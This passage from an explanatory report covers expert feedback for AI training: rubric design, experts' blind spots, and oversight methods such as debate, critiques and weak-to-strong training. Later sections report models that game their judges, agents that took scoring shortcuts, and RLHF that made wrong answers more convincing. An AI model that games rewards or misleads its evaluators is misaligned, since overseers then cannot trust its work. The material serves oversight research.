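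Criteria that named specific facts were the most useful for catching errors. In a separate test with pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed these criteria from detailed rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. But no one can list every wrong dose a model might give. Checking claims against medical sources caught some of the errors the rubrics missed, although it also flagged some of the original answers.

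### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much less accurately a model judges answers when it has to write its own criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Many pairs were deliberately misleading, with a worse answer that was longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers. The table shows how often different judges picked the better answer.

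| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Generating more criteria did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% no matter how many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per task. The five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion.

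The models often missed requirements that the instruction didn't state. In one example, a user asked how much 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer based on an assumed rate of 3%. A triage rubric could go wrong in the same way by rewarding an immediate verdict when a good nurse would first ask about breathlessness.

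These results seem to conflict with the finding that physicians' rubrics and model-written ones trained equally good models. One difference is that Gunjal and colleagues' best generator had a reference answer, while the models in *RubricBench* had only the instruction. Gunjal and colleagues' generated rubrics also did worse when the generator had no reference answer. The pairs in *RubricBench* were also unusually hard, so the gap on everyday questions is probably smaller.

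Even with a human-written rubric, the best judges picked the wrong answer about 15% of the time. Sometimes a judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

Experts also write poor criteria. *Rubricon* excluded one set of expert chemistry rubrics because some criteria were vague and the demands for numerical precision were inconsistent. It also found that physicians' own answers in HealthBench did not score highly on its rubrics. Physicians may ask for more in a rubric than they would put in an answer themselves. A developer should therefore score the expert's answer with the expert's rubric before training, and change one or the other if the score is low.

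A good compromise is to have a model draft the rubric and an expert revise it. *Rubricon* recommends this even for its own method, whose rankings of answers had an average correlation of only 0.428 with rankings from expert rubrics. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, human revision mainly made criteria stricter and more specific.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

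As a model improves, more of its answers meet every criterion, and the rubric stops distinguishing between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, showed that mistakes at the top of the scale do the most damage. When training maximises a reward $r$ but penalises drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

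where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the weight of an answer scoring 1.0 by about 22,000, one scoring 0.9 by about 8,100, and one scoring 0.2 by about 7. If the rubric confuses two poor answers, the trained model will rarely write either. But if it swaps the scores of two equally likely answers that deserve 0.9 and 1.0, the worse one ends up almost three times as likely as the better one.

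Zhang and colleagues refined rubrics by repeating these steps:

1. Score a set of answers from strong models with the current rubric.
2. Take the two answers with the highest scores.
3. Ask a language model what distinguishes them, and add that to the rubric.

In one medical case, two strong answers had tied. The new criterion required saying that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer did. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on health questions. The win rate is against a stronger version of the same model.

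| Rubric used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Same, with answers from a wider range of models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The HealthBench scores are better evidence than the win rates, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the training rubrics and judged the wins. Refined rubrics also delayed the point at which further training made the model worse. But when two answers were both strong, the final rubric scored the one GPT-4.1 preferred higher only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the first draft, with ties counted as mistakes.

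A model proposed all the new criteria in these experiments, but an expert could propose them too. If the nurse compared two excellent pieces of triage advice, she might notice that only one includes repeating the ECG if the first is normal and the pain continues. She might never have thought of that criterion while writing a rubric from scratch.

### A checklist for writing and revising a rubric

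1. Write the first draft before reading any model's answers, so that they don't influence what you ask for. Consider whether a good answer would ask a question or decline part of the task.
2. Put only one requirement in each criterion. If it contains "and", try splitting it.
3. Include the expected content. "Names a heart attack as the likely cause" is easier to judge than "names the right condition". Avoid "such as" and "including" if every item is necessary, because judges may have instructions to accept a single example.
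4. Test the weights on pairs of imagined answers. If the rubric prefers the one you would reject, change the weights. If no strength could make up for a fault, set the reward to zero when it occurs.
5. Add penalties for the most dangerous specific errors, for false claims in general and for padding. Check that each penalty applies when the fault is present, not when it is absent.
6. Score several real answers, including the expert's own. Remove criteria that every answer meets, and investigate any that weak answers meet more often than strong ones.
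7. Ask a model to write a bad answer that still scores well, then turn its faults into new criteria. Of all the steps in *Rubricon*'s first round of refinement, this one brought the rankings closest to those from expert rubrics.
8. Compare the two best answers and add whatever makes one of them better. Repeat this as the model improves.
9. Have an expert mark a sample of answers with the same rubric, and rewrite any criterion on which the expert and the judge often differ.
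10. During training, run the same blind comparison of older and newer answers as for a discriminator, and don't show the experts the rubric. If they stop preferring the new answers, revise it.

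## Why experts misjudge what a learner will do

When a nurse writes a rationale for the case of a man with an aching jaw, she is also predicting that a model trained on her words will handle the next such patient better. Research on human learners suggests that experts are bad at this kind of prediction, and sometimes worse than people who know less.

### Predicting how a beginner will do

Pamela Hinds named the problem the curse of expertise in a 1999 study. She had people with different amounts of experience predict how long novices would need to learn the basics of a piece of telephone equipment. The experts predicted less accurately than people with intermediate experience, according to Loewenstein, Moore and Weber's *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (2006). Hinds also tried to correct the experts' estimates by having them recall how they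 had learned the skill or by giving them a list of problems that beginners run into, but neither helped, according to a blog post from OpenSesame, an online-course company.

Loewenstein and colleagues found a similar effect without professional experts. They had students predict how long another student would take to solve a puzzle. Students who knew the solution predicted 216 seconds on average, and those who didn't predicted 281. The actual average was 422 seconds, which is an underestimate because eight of the 14 students who tried the puzzle never finished and were counted as taking the ten-minute limit. The payment rules gave predictors a reason to guess low, but they were the same for both groups, so they don't explain the difference between the groups.

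Another 53 students could tie their own pay to a predictor who knew the solution or one who didn't, and 62% chose one who knew it. A developer makes the same choice by asking the most knowledgeable specialist available which tasks a model will find easy.

Experts can also get the order of difficulty wrong. For example, a story problem might ask for the hourly wage of a waiter who works four hours, gets 20 dollars in tips and takes home 80 dollars. The same problem as an equation is $4x + 20 = 80$. In *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000), about three quarters of the high school teachers expected equations to be easiest for algebra students, but equations were the hardest. *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004) confirmed that beginners solved simple story problems more often than the matching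 equations. A student can solve the waiter problem by subtracting the tips and dividing by four, without knowing any algebra.

The teachers' ranking closely matched the order in which textbooks introduce the problems, so they may have learned it from the books. But their own fluency probably mattered too. In *An investigation of teachers' beliefs of students' algebra development* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000), a study of 105 teachers, high school teachers had the most training in mathematics but made the worst predictions, while middle school teachers made the best. Nathan and Koedinger call this an expert blind spot, in which people who read equations with ease forget that the notation must itself be learned.

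### When your own knowledge stands in for the learner's

The usual explanation is that people guess what is in someone else's mind by consulting their own. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of a famous tune. The tappers thought the tune was obvious, presumably because they heard the melody in their heads, but listeners, who heard only the taps, rarely found it easy to identify.

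Another of their own experiments shows the substitution in numbers. Students watched two nearly identical pictures alternate on a screen and predicted how many of their classmates would spot the difference. About 20% did. Students who started without knowing the difference predicted 30% on average, and those who knew it predicted 58%. One simple model of the bias treats a prediction as a weighted average,

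$$\text{prediction} = w \times \text{own state} + (1-w) \times \text{guess without the knowledge}$$

where $w = 0$ means no bias. Someone who knows the difference sees it every time, so their own state is 100%. Solving $58 = 100w + 30(1-w)$ gives $w = 0.4$.

The students who had to look for the difference themselves followed the same pattern. The 13 who found it predicted that 63% of their classmates would find it too, while the others predicted 22%. The 13 had just experienced how hard the difference was to find without being told, but they still overestimated how many others would find it.

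This is not the whole explanation, so relying less on one's own knowledge may not be enough to fix the problem. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) tested the explanation with trivia questions. In the first experiment, 131 students went through 40 questions three times. Each time, they answered the questions, saw the right answers, and estimated how many people would know each answer without studying it. Their own accuracy rose from 43% to 88%, while their average estimate for other people rose from 53% to 57%. The true figure was 44%. They also got worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, as the correlation between estimated and real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

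When students did not have to answer each question before estimating its difficulty, their estimates stopped getting worse, even though they still learned the answers. In the last experiment, Tullis and Feder compared the two procedures with 352 students who had studied some questions more than others. The students who estimated first relied less on their own performance, which had a weight of 0.48 in their estimates, compared with 0.55 for those who answered first. But the two groups' estimates had almost the same correlation with real difficulty, at 0.47 and 0.48.

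Tullis and Feder conclude that people misjudge others mainly because they lack good evidence about them. Someone who sets aside their own experience has nothing better to replace it with. This may explain why neither explicit warnings nor payment for accuracy removed the bias in earlier studies that Tullis and Feder cite. The results don't entirely rule out the substitution account, since both groups gave a student's own performance more weight than the roughly 0.35 it deserved.

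Knowledge can also help a predictor. Students in one of these experiments were better at judging which questions were harder when they saw the answers, probably because an obscure answer is a sign of a hard question. Loewenstein and colleagues make a similar point about trivia, and warn against generalising from puzzles whose solutions look obvious afterwards. A nurse may therefore predict correctly that a model will miss a rare disease, yet fail to predict that it will miss something she recognises at a glance.

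### Experts who agree and are still wrong

*Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from classrooms, which are closer to professional work than studies of students and trivia. The researchers collected 1,492 accounts in which Czech trainee teachers described a difficult pupil, what the teacher did, and how it turned out. Five education experts read 310 of these cases and judged whether each ended in failure, partial or short-term success, or long-term success. Their judgements matched the recorded outcome in 57.3% to 64.2% of cases. Always guessing long-term success, the most common outcome, would have been right about 45% of the time in the full collection.

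The experts agreed with each other in 82.6% of cases, far more often than their judgments matched what had happened. They evidently shared an idea of good teaching that was only loosely related to results. A developer who judged these experts only by how often they agreed with each other would have trusted them too much.

But the experts' predictions were inferred from ratings. The experts rated how appropriate each intervention was, from −2 to +2, and Štefánik and colleagues converted the ratings into predicted outcomes. Only a rating of −2 counted as predicting failure, so an expert who thought an intervention mildly harmful (−1) was credited with predicting partial success. This may be why the best expert's most common mistake was to predict short-term success for an intervention that failed. The trainees also judged the outcomes of their own interventions and knew the pupils, whereas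 the experts had only a few paragraphs to go on.

The best language model, Qwen-3-30B, scored 58.0%, slightly below the best expert. With 310 cases, each score has a margin of error of about five points, so this gap is uncertain. But the model had trouble distinguishing short-term from long-term success, while the experts were good at recognising long-term success.

### Predicting what a model can do

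Experts predicting what a human beginner will do can at least remember being beginners themselves. Even an accurate memory is a poor guide to a language model, which can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easy one in ways no person would.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from what they see a model do. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. Mistakes seemed to influence them more than successes. According to a program fitted to the data, the average chance of a revision was 46% after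 a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Expecting someone who solves one problem to solve similar ones is reasonable with people but can be wrong with models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked who was playing where in a football match after several players had swapped positions. Study participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve a similar problem with nearly the same wording, but the model failed.

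Errors like this can make a stronger model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues describe two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, and its user realizes this and gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a combination no mathematics student would expect. Its user concludes that it can do all mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problems, it gets a third of them wrong, while the weaker model makes no mistakes.

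To test real models, the researchers scored how well people's confidence matched each model's answers. If $b$ is a person's confidence that an answer will be right, and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if not, the score before scaling is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger $\alpha$ suits work where mistakes have serious consequences. It corresponds to a cautious user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This threshold is 50% when $\alpha = 1$ and 99% when $\alpha = 99$.

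| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the lower threshold and the worst at the higher one, but the differences in the last column are tiny. At a 99% threshold the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so 0.379 means that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The scaling also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4's users would have received more wrong answers. The confidence figures are estimates from the fitted program, each person saw only one earlier answer, and all these models are now old.

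Vafa and colleagues surveyed the general public and found that after a brief look at a model, people were more than 60% confident in answers that were wrong, whichever model wrote them. An expert who tries a triage model on three difficult heart cases and likes the results may therefore ask for no training data on simple ones. Professionals may judge better than the public in their own field, but they know which cases are hard for people, and those may not be the cases that are hard for a model.

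### Rating training data and judging your own speed

Experts also misjudge which texts a model will learn from. Correct solutions by skilled mathematicians can make a model worse, and the effect of the web pages from which models first learn language is similarly uncertain. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of filtering these pages by training a model on each filtered set with everything else held fixed. For the same study, AI researchers rated the quality of several hundred pages. Filters that agreed more closely with these ratings did not reliably produce better models. One of the best filters was a simple classifier that selected text resembling answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain words.

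The raters knew a great deal about language models, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the result. They were judging whether a page was good to read, not whether it added anything to billions of other pages. The experiment doesn't show that a doctor's ratings of medical advice would be equally unhelpful, since that advice is much closer than these pages to what the model has to produce.

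Experience of using AI doesn't guarantee accurate judgement either. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. It lengthened their time by 19%, but even after finishing the tasks they believed it had saved them 20%. Those tools are long out of date, and in a 2026 update METR reported signs of a speed-up, though it said the new data were unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The slowdown therefore no longer applies, but the lesson about self-assessment doesn't depend on how good the tools were.

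### Measure instead of asking

Ken Koedinger, one of the researchers behind the algebra studies, recommends data over intuition. In PBS's *Four Secrets to Lift the Curse of Expertise*, he points out that online courses record every keystroke, which shows designers where learners get stuck. An AI developer can go further, because it can train the same learner twice. For a new kind of expert signal, the procedure could be:

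1. **Set the test aside first.** Use real cases with known outcomes, from patients who appear nowhere in the training data. The experts who supply the signal should neither write the test nor see it, because they would probably leave the same things out of both.
2. **Collect a pilot batch,** such as 500 cases instead of the 10,000 in the full plan.
3. **Record predictions.** Everyone involved writes down how much they expect the signal to help, and how sure they are.
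4. **Train with and without the signal.** The two models should differ in nothing else. To test rationales, for example, train the control on the same cases and labels with the rationales deleted.
5. **Repeat both kinds of training** with different random starting points. If scores vary by two points from run to run, the gap between two single runs will vary by about 2.8 points even when the signal does nothing.
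6. **Run both models on the same test cases,** then score the predictions.
7. **Read the cases that got worse.** They may show what the model learned instead of what the expert meant.

A pilot study can miss a benefit that appears only with more data. Training on 125, 250 and 500 cases shows whether the gain is still growing.

The test usually needs to be larger than people expect. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether rationales raise the triage model's accuracy from 70% to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size. If each model answered different cases, it would need about 1,250 for each. Giving both models the same cases is more efficient, because only the cases on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Let $b$ be the share that only the model trained with rationales gets right, and $c$ the share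 that only the control gets right. The number of cases is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

where 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks.

| Only the new model is right | Only the control is right | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | about 210 |
| 10% | 5% | about 460 |
| 20% | 15% | about 1,090 |

The gain is five points in every row. The test has to be larger when training changes many answers in both directions. A test of 100 cases would be nearly useless in the middle row, since its margin of error would be about 7.5 points, which is larger than the gain.

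Suppose the hospital tests both models on 460 cases. The new model corrects 41 of the control's mistakes and makes 32 new ones. The measured gain is 9/460, or 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +5.6. The hospital can't tell whether the rationales helped, and a gain of five points looks unlikely. The interval doesn't include variation between training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger. Before paying for 9,500 more rationales, the hospital should find out why the new model got those 32 cases wrong.

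The hospital can now score the predictions too. The Brier score is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. Suppose the event was a measured gain of at least five points, and it didn't happen. A nurse who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and an engineer who gave it 40% scores 0.16. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A pessimist could easily score well on a single pilot by chance, so the hospital should average the scores over many pilots.

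Predictions about single cases build up a record faster. A nurse who isn't writing any of the rationales could predict which of 50 test cases the trained model will get right. If she does no better than someone who assumes the model will get every case right, the hospital should stop relying on her to judge which cases are hard for the model, however good she is at triage.

Seeing real results may also change whom people trust. In the last experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants repeatedly chose whose predictions would determine their pay, and paid a small fee if they chose someone who already knew the answer. From the third round on, they learned the true result after each choice. The share who chose the informed predictor fell from 32% in the third round to 19% in the sixth.

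## Using experts to oversee work they cannot fully check

A hospital can test its triage model because it eventually learns which patients had heart attacks. The developer of a model that does new physics calculations or writes large computer programs may have no such outcome to check against, only an expert's opinion of whether the work is right. That opinion becomes less reliable as the work gets harder to check, or as the model produces more of it.

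Once a model does a job better than the expert, training it to copy the expert's demonstrations would make it worse. The expert may still be able to judge the model's work, but that takes time. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes per grading. At that rate, grading 1,000 reports a day would take more than 200 people working full-time. Some work also contains mistakes that an expert working alone would not find in any reasonable amount of time.

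### When the expert's answer is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 without hints, at a total cost of about $116.

The agent's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the experts' answers. When the researchers consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the agent's answer was right in each of these cases.

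A faulty expert solution does more harm in training than in a test. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 15 of 16 attempts and makes the expert's mistake in the other. If the reward depends on matching the expert's answer, only the wrong attempt earns reward, so RL makes the mistake more common.

Such errors are widespread in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that a strong model had apparently failed. In three sets of problems from public sources, only 4 of 152 apparent failures were the model's fault. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers, or grading programs that rejected correct answers written in a different form. In a fourth set, written by specialists, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one more.

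Comparing an expert's answers with a strong model's is a way to find the expert's mistakes with little effort. But it can't reveal a mistake that both make. *TheoPhysEval* also graded only final answers, so a faulty derivation that reached the right number would have counted as correct.

### Measuring whether oversight works

If experts can't check the work, it is hard to know whether a method for helping them is any good. Researchers get around this by testing the method on people who know less than the experts. The design, called sandwiching, comes from a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

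1. The researchers choose a task that a model can do better than most people but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts supervise the model, using the method under test and no help from experts.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the results are good.
4. Experts mark the results.

The non-experts are in the same position as experts will be with a stronger model, except that someone can tell them afterwards where they went wrong. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in which people could chat with a model while answering multiple-choice questions, and their responses were checked against known answers instead of by experts.

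| | Specialised exam questions | Questions on a long story, in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, voting as a group | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but they became overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, higher than their accuracy. When the group's vote was almost certain, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Bowman and colleagues also did two things that would be impossible with work nobody can check. They left out the best of the five participants on each task, who had beaten the model without help, and they showed participants the right answer after each question.

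The benefit of adding people has shrunk as models have improved. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from more than 420 people on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the people 49.9%. Using the people's answers where the model's confidence was low raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have added more.

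Research has produced four main aids for overseers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Model-written critiques

A second model can critique an answer by listing possible mistakes, so that the expert checks those points instead of having to search for them. In experiments from 2022 to 2024, critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

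*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with a weaker model as the judge. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points compared with showing the judge only the output of the model that wrote the answer, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Letting the two models reply to each other brought no measurable improvement over a single critique.

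In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once the judge had a critique to read, it also did its own checking much less often and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can easily measure whether it is more accurate than the judge and how much less the judge checks answers when given a critique.

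Human experts can also accept criticism without checking it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. They found that the AI had raised some important points that the human reviewers had missed. But on one paper, one scientist marked three AI criticisms as correct and gave the same comment for each, admitting to no expertise in the analysis and adding that "this critique seems reasonable".

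### Debate before a judge

A critic may not look hard for errors if it isn't rewarded for being right. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and each is rewarded for convincing the judge. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one. For example, if one step of a 500-step proof is wrong, the opponent can point to it, and the judge needs to check only that step.

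*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

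The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. Groups of judges with weighted votes reached 65.3%. When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not quite statistically significant. Both models started with much less room to improve than the human judges did.

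Debate can also supply the reward for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with an automatic check reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy held up much better after the peak with a critic, which matters because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

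The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange, until Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. The limit worked, but it could stop a critic from explaining a complicated mistake.

### Splitting the task into parts

An expert who can't check a whole report may be able to check each of its claims. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes splitting any part that is too hard to verify until every part can be checked.

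Xu and colleagues tried this on the questions where their model was least confident. The model broke each question into about nine parts, answered them, passed the parts it was unsure of to a person, and then combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, 18 on very hard academic questions, and 10 on questions that required searching for facts, but it fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the comparison used only 122 questions in total.

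Splitting tasks into subtasks did not help detect deception. When the task was to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening. None of them was about whether the AI was being deceptive, so checking every subtask correctly would not have helped.

Small mistakes can also add up. If a conclusion depends on nine parts and the expert judges each one correctly 95% of the time, all nine judgements will be right only 63% of the time. Someone therefore has to check both the parts and how they fit together.

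### Training a strong model on weaker labels

Weak-to-strong training accepts the expert's flawed labels and aims to make the model better than its teacher, whereas the other aids try to improve the expert's judgement. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains the idea as drawing out knowledge already in the strong model. If a model has learned a lot about heart attacks from medical texts, a nurse's labels may mainly need to show it which judgement the hospital wants. Her occasional slips should largely average out, but the model may still learn her consistent mistakes.

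Researchers test this with a small model as the teacher and measure how much of the performance gap the larger one recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the teacher's labels} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with true labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on true labels. If the strong model scores 65% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

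In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem and recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about 18,000 dollars. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78 on its own, estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong and corrected the labels accordingly, much as Dawid and Skene did with their anaesthetists.

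The results were weaker elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the performance gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. In the same study, one of the leading methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which could have been chance. The size difference between teacher and student may also matter, since *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when it was smaller.

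The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels, an advantage a real overseer would lack. Some agents took shortcuts. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they understood the task.

### When approval makes wrong answers more convincing

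If people reward answers that look right, a model can get more reward by making its answers look better. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that this happens in ordinary training on human feedback, even when nobody intends it. In one of their results, as summarised in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), people rated the model's performance 9.4 points higher after training, while its true performance fell by 1.8 points. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that training had improved the model.

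Unintended deception is hard to detect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a detector trained to spot deliberate deception did not work on the unintended kind. It also points out that invented references fit the same pattern. An answer with references looks well supported, and someone has to look them up to find out whether they exist. Developers tend to skip this expensive step when collecting preferences.

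Wrong answers can look good even without that training pressure. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added misleading details to questions from a graduate economics exam. The models then got far more answers wrong, but they explained their answers almost as often (92.4% versus 93.2% of the time) and about as coherently. An examiner who took clear writing as a sign of sound reasoning would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

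### How help can mislead the checker

An aid that improves average accuracy can still make an expert worse at catching the model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the 5.3-point gain was not statistically significant. People mostly adopted the model's answer, so they added little when the model was wrong.

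The kind of help people get affects how well they catch errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Model-written explanations led them to rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Relevant passages from the document also saved time and were a better compromise between speed and accuracy, although the full document may be safer for complicated checks.

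Bowman and colleagues cite evidence that people work less well with an AI when they see its answer before trying the problem themselves. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found a similar effect in model judges, which rejected 13% more wrong answers when they first answered the question themselves. They rejected 25% more when instructed to decide conservatively.

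Training a model on an expert's verdicts can make a misleading aid much more harmful. Suppose a nurse working alone catches 70% of a triage model's bad advice, and a critic model flags 80% of it. With the critic's notes, she catches 95% of the flagged cases but only 50% of the others, because the lack of a warning reassures her. Overall, she catches 86%. But if the hospital uses her verdicts as a reward, the mistakes that the critic misses are the most likely to be rewarded. If training leaves only those mistakes, she will catch 50%, compared with the 70% she caught without help.

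### Planting errors to measure the checker

A developer can find out how many mistakes an expert misses by planting some. *DeepFact* (2026) used this method on specialists with PhD-level training who were checking claims in AI-written research reports. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the real ones. To make a false claim, they altered a real one, imitating the kinds of mistakes that models make. Planting an error takes little expertise, because the person only has to confirm that the change made the claim false. The researchers concluded that the specialists' unaided checking was unreliable.

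Researchers can plant errors in the aid as well. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people report illegal posts with an AI assistant's help and others work alone. Each assisted person gets correct help on one post and faulty help on another. The faulty help may be nearly right, too broad or irrelevant. Comparing assisted people with those who work alone shows whether faulty help is worse than no help.

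Planting errors also lets researchers estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. If a nurse catches 60 of 80 planted errors, her catch rate is 75%, give or take about 9 points. If she also finds 18 real errors, there were probably about 24 in total (18/0.75), so she missed about 6. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Obvious errors would make her look more reliable than she is, so it is best to copy mistakes that an expert has missed before.

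### Spending scarce expert hours

Suppose the triage model gives 5,000 pieces of advice a week, and a senior nurse has 20 hours to review them. At six minutes each, she can read 200, or 4%. The hospital might divide her time like this:

| Use of her time | Hours | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 9 | 90 |
| Cases where judge models disagree | 6 | 60 |
| Planted errors | 2 | 20 |
| Escalated cases, at twice the usual time | 3 | 15 |

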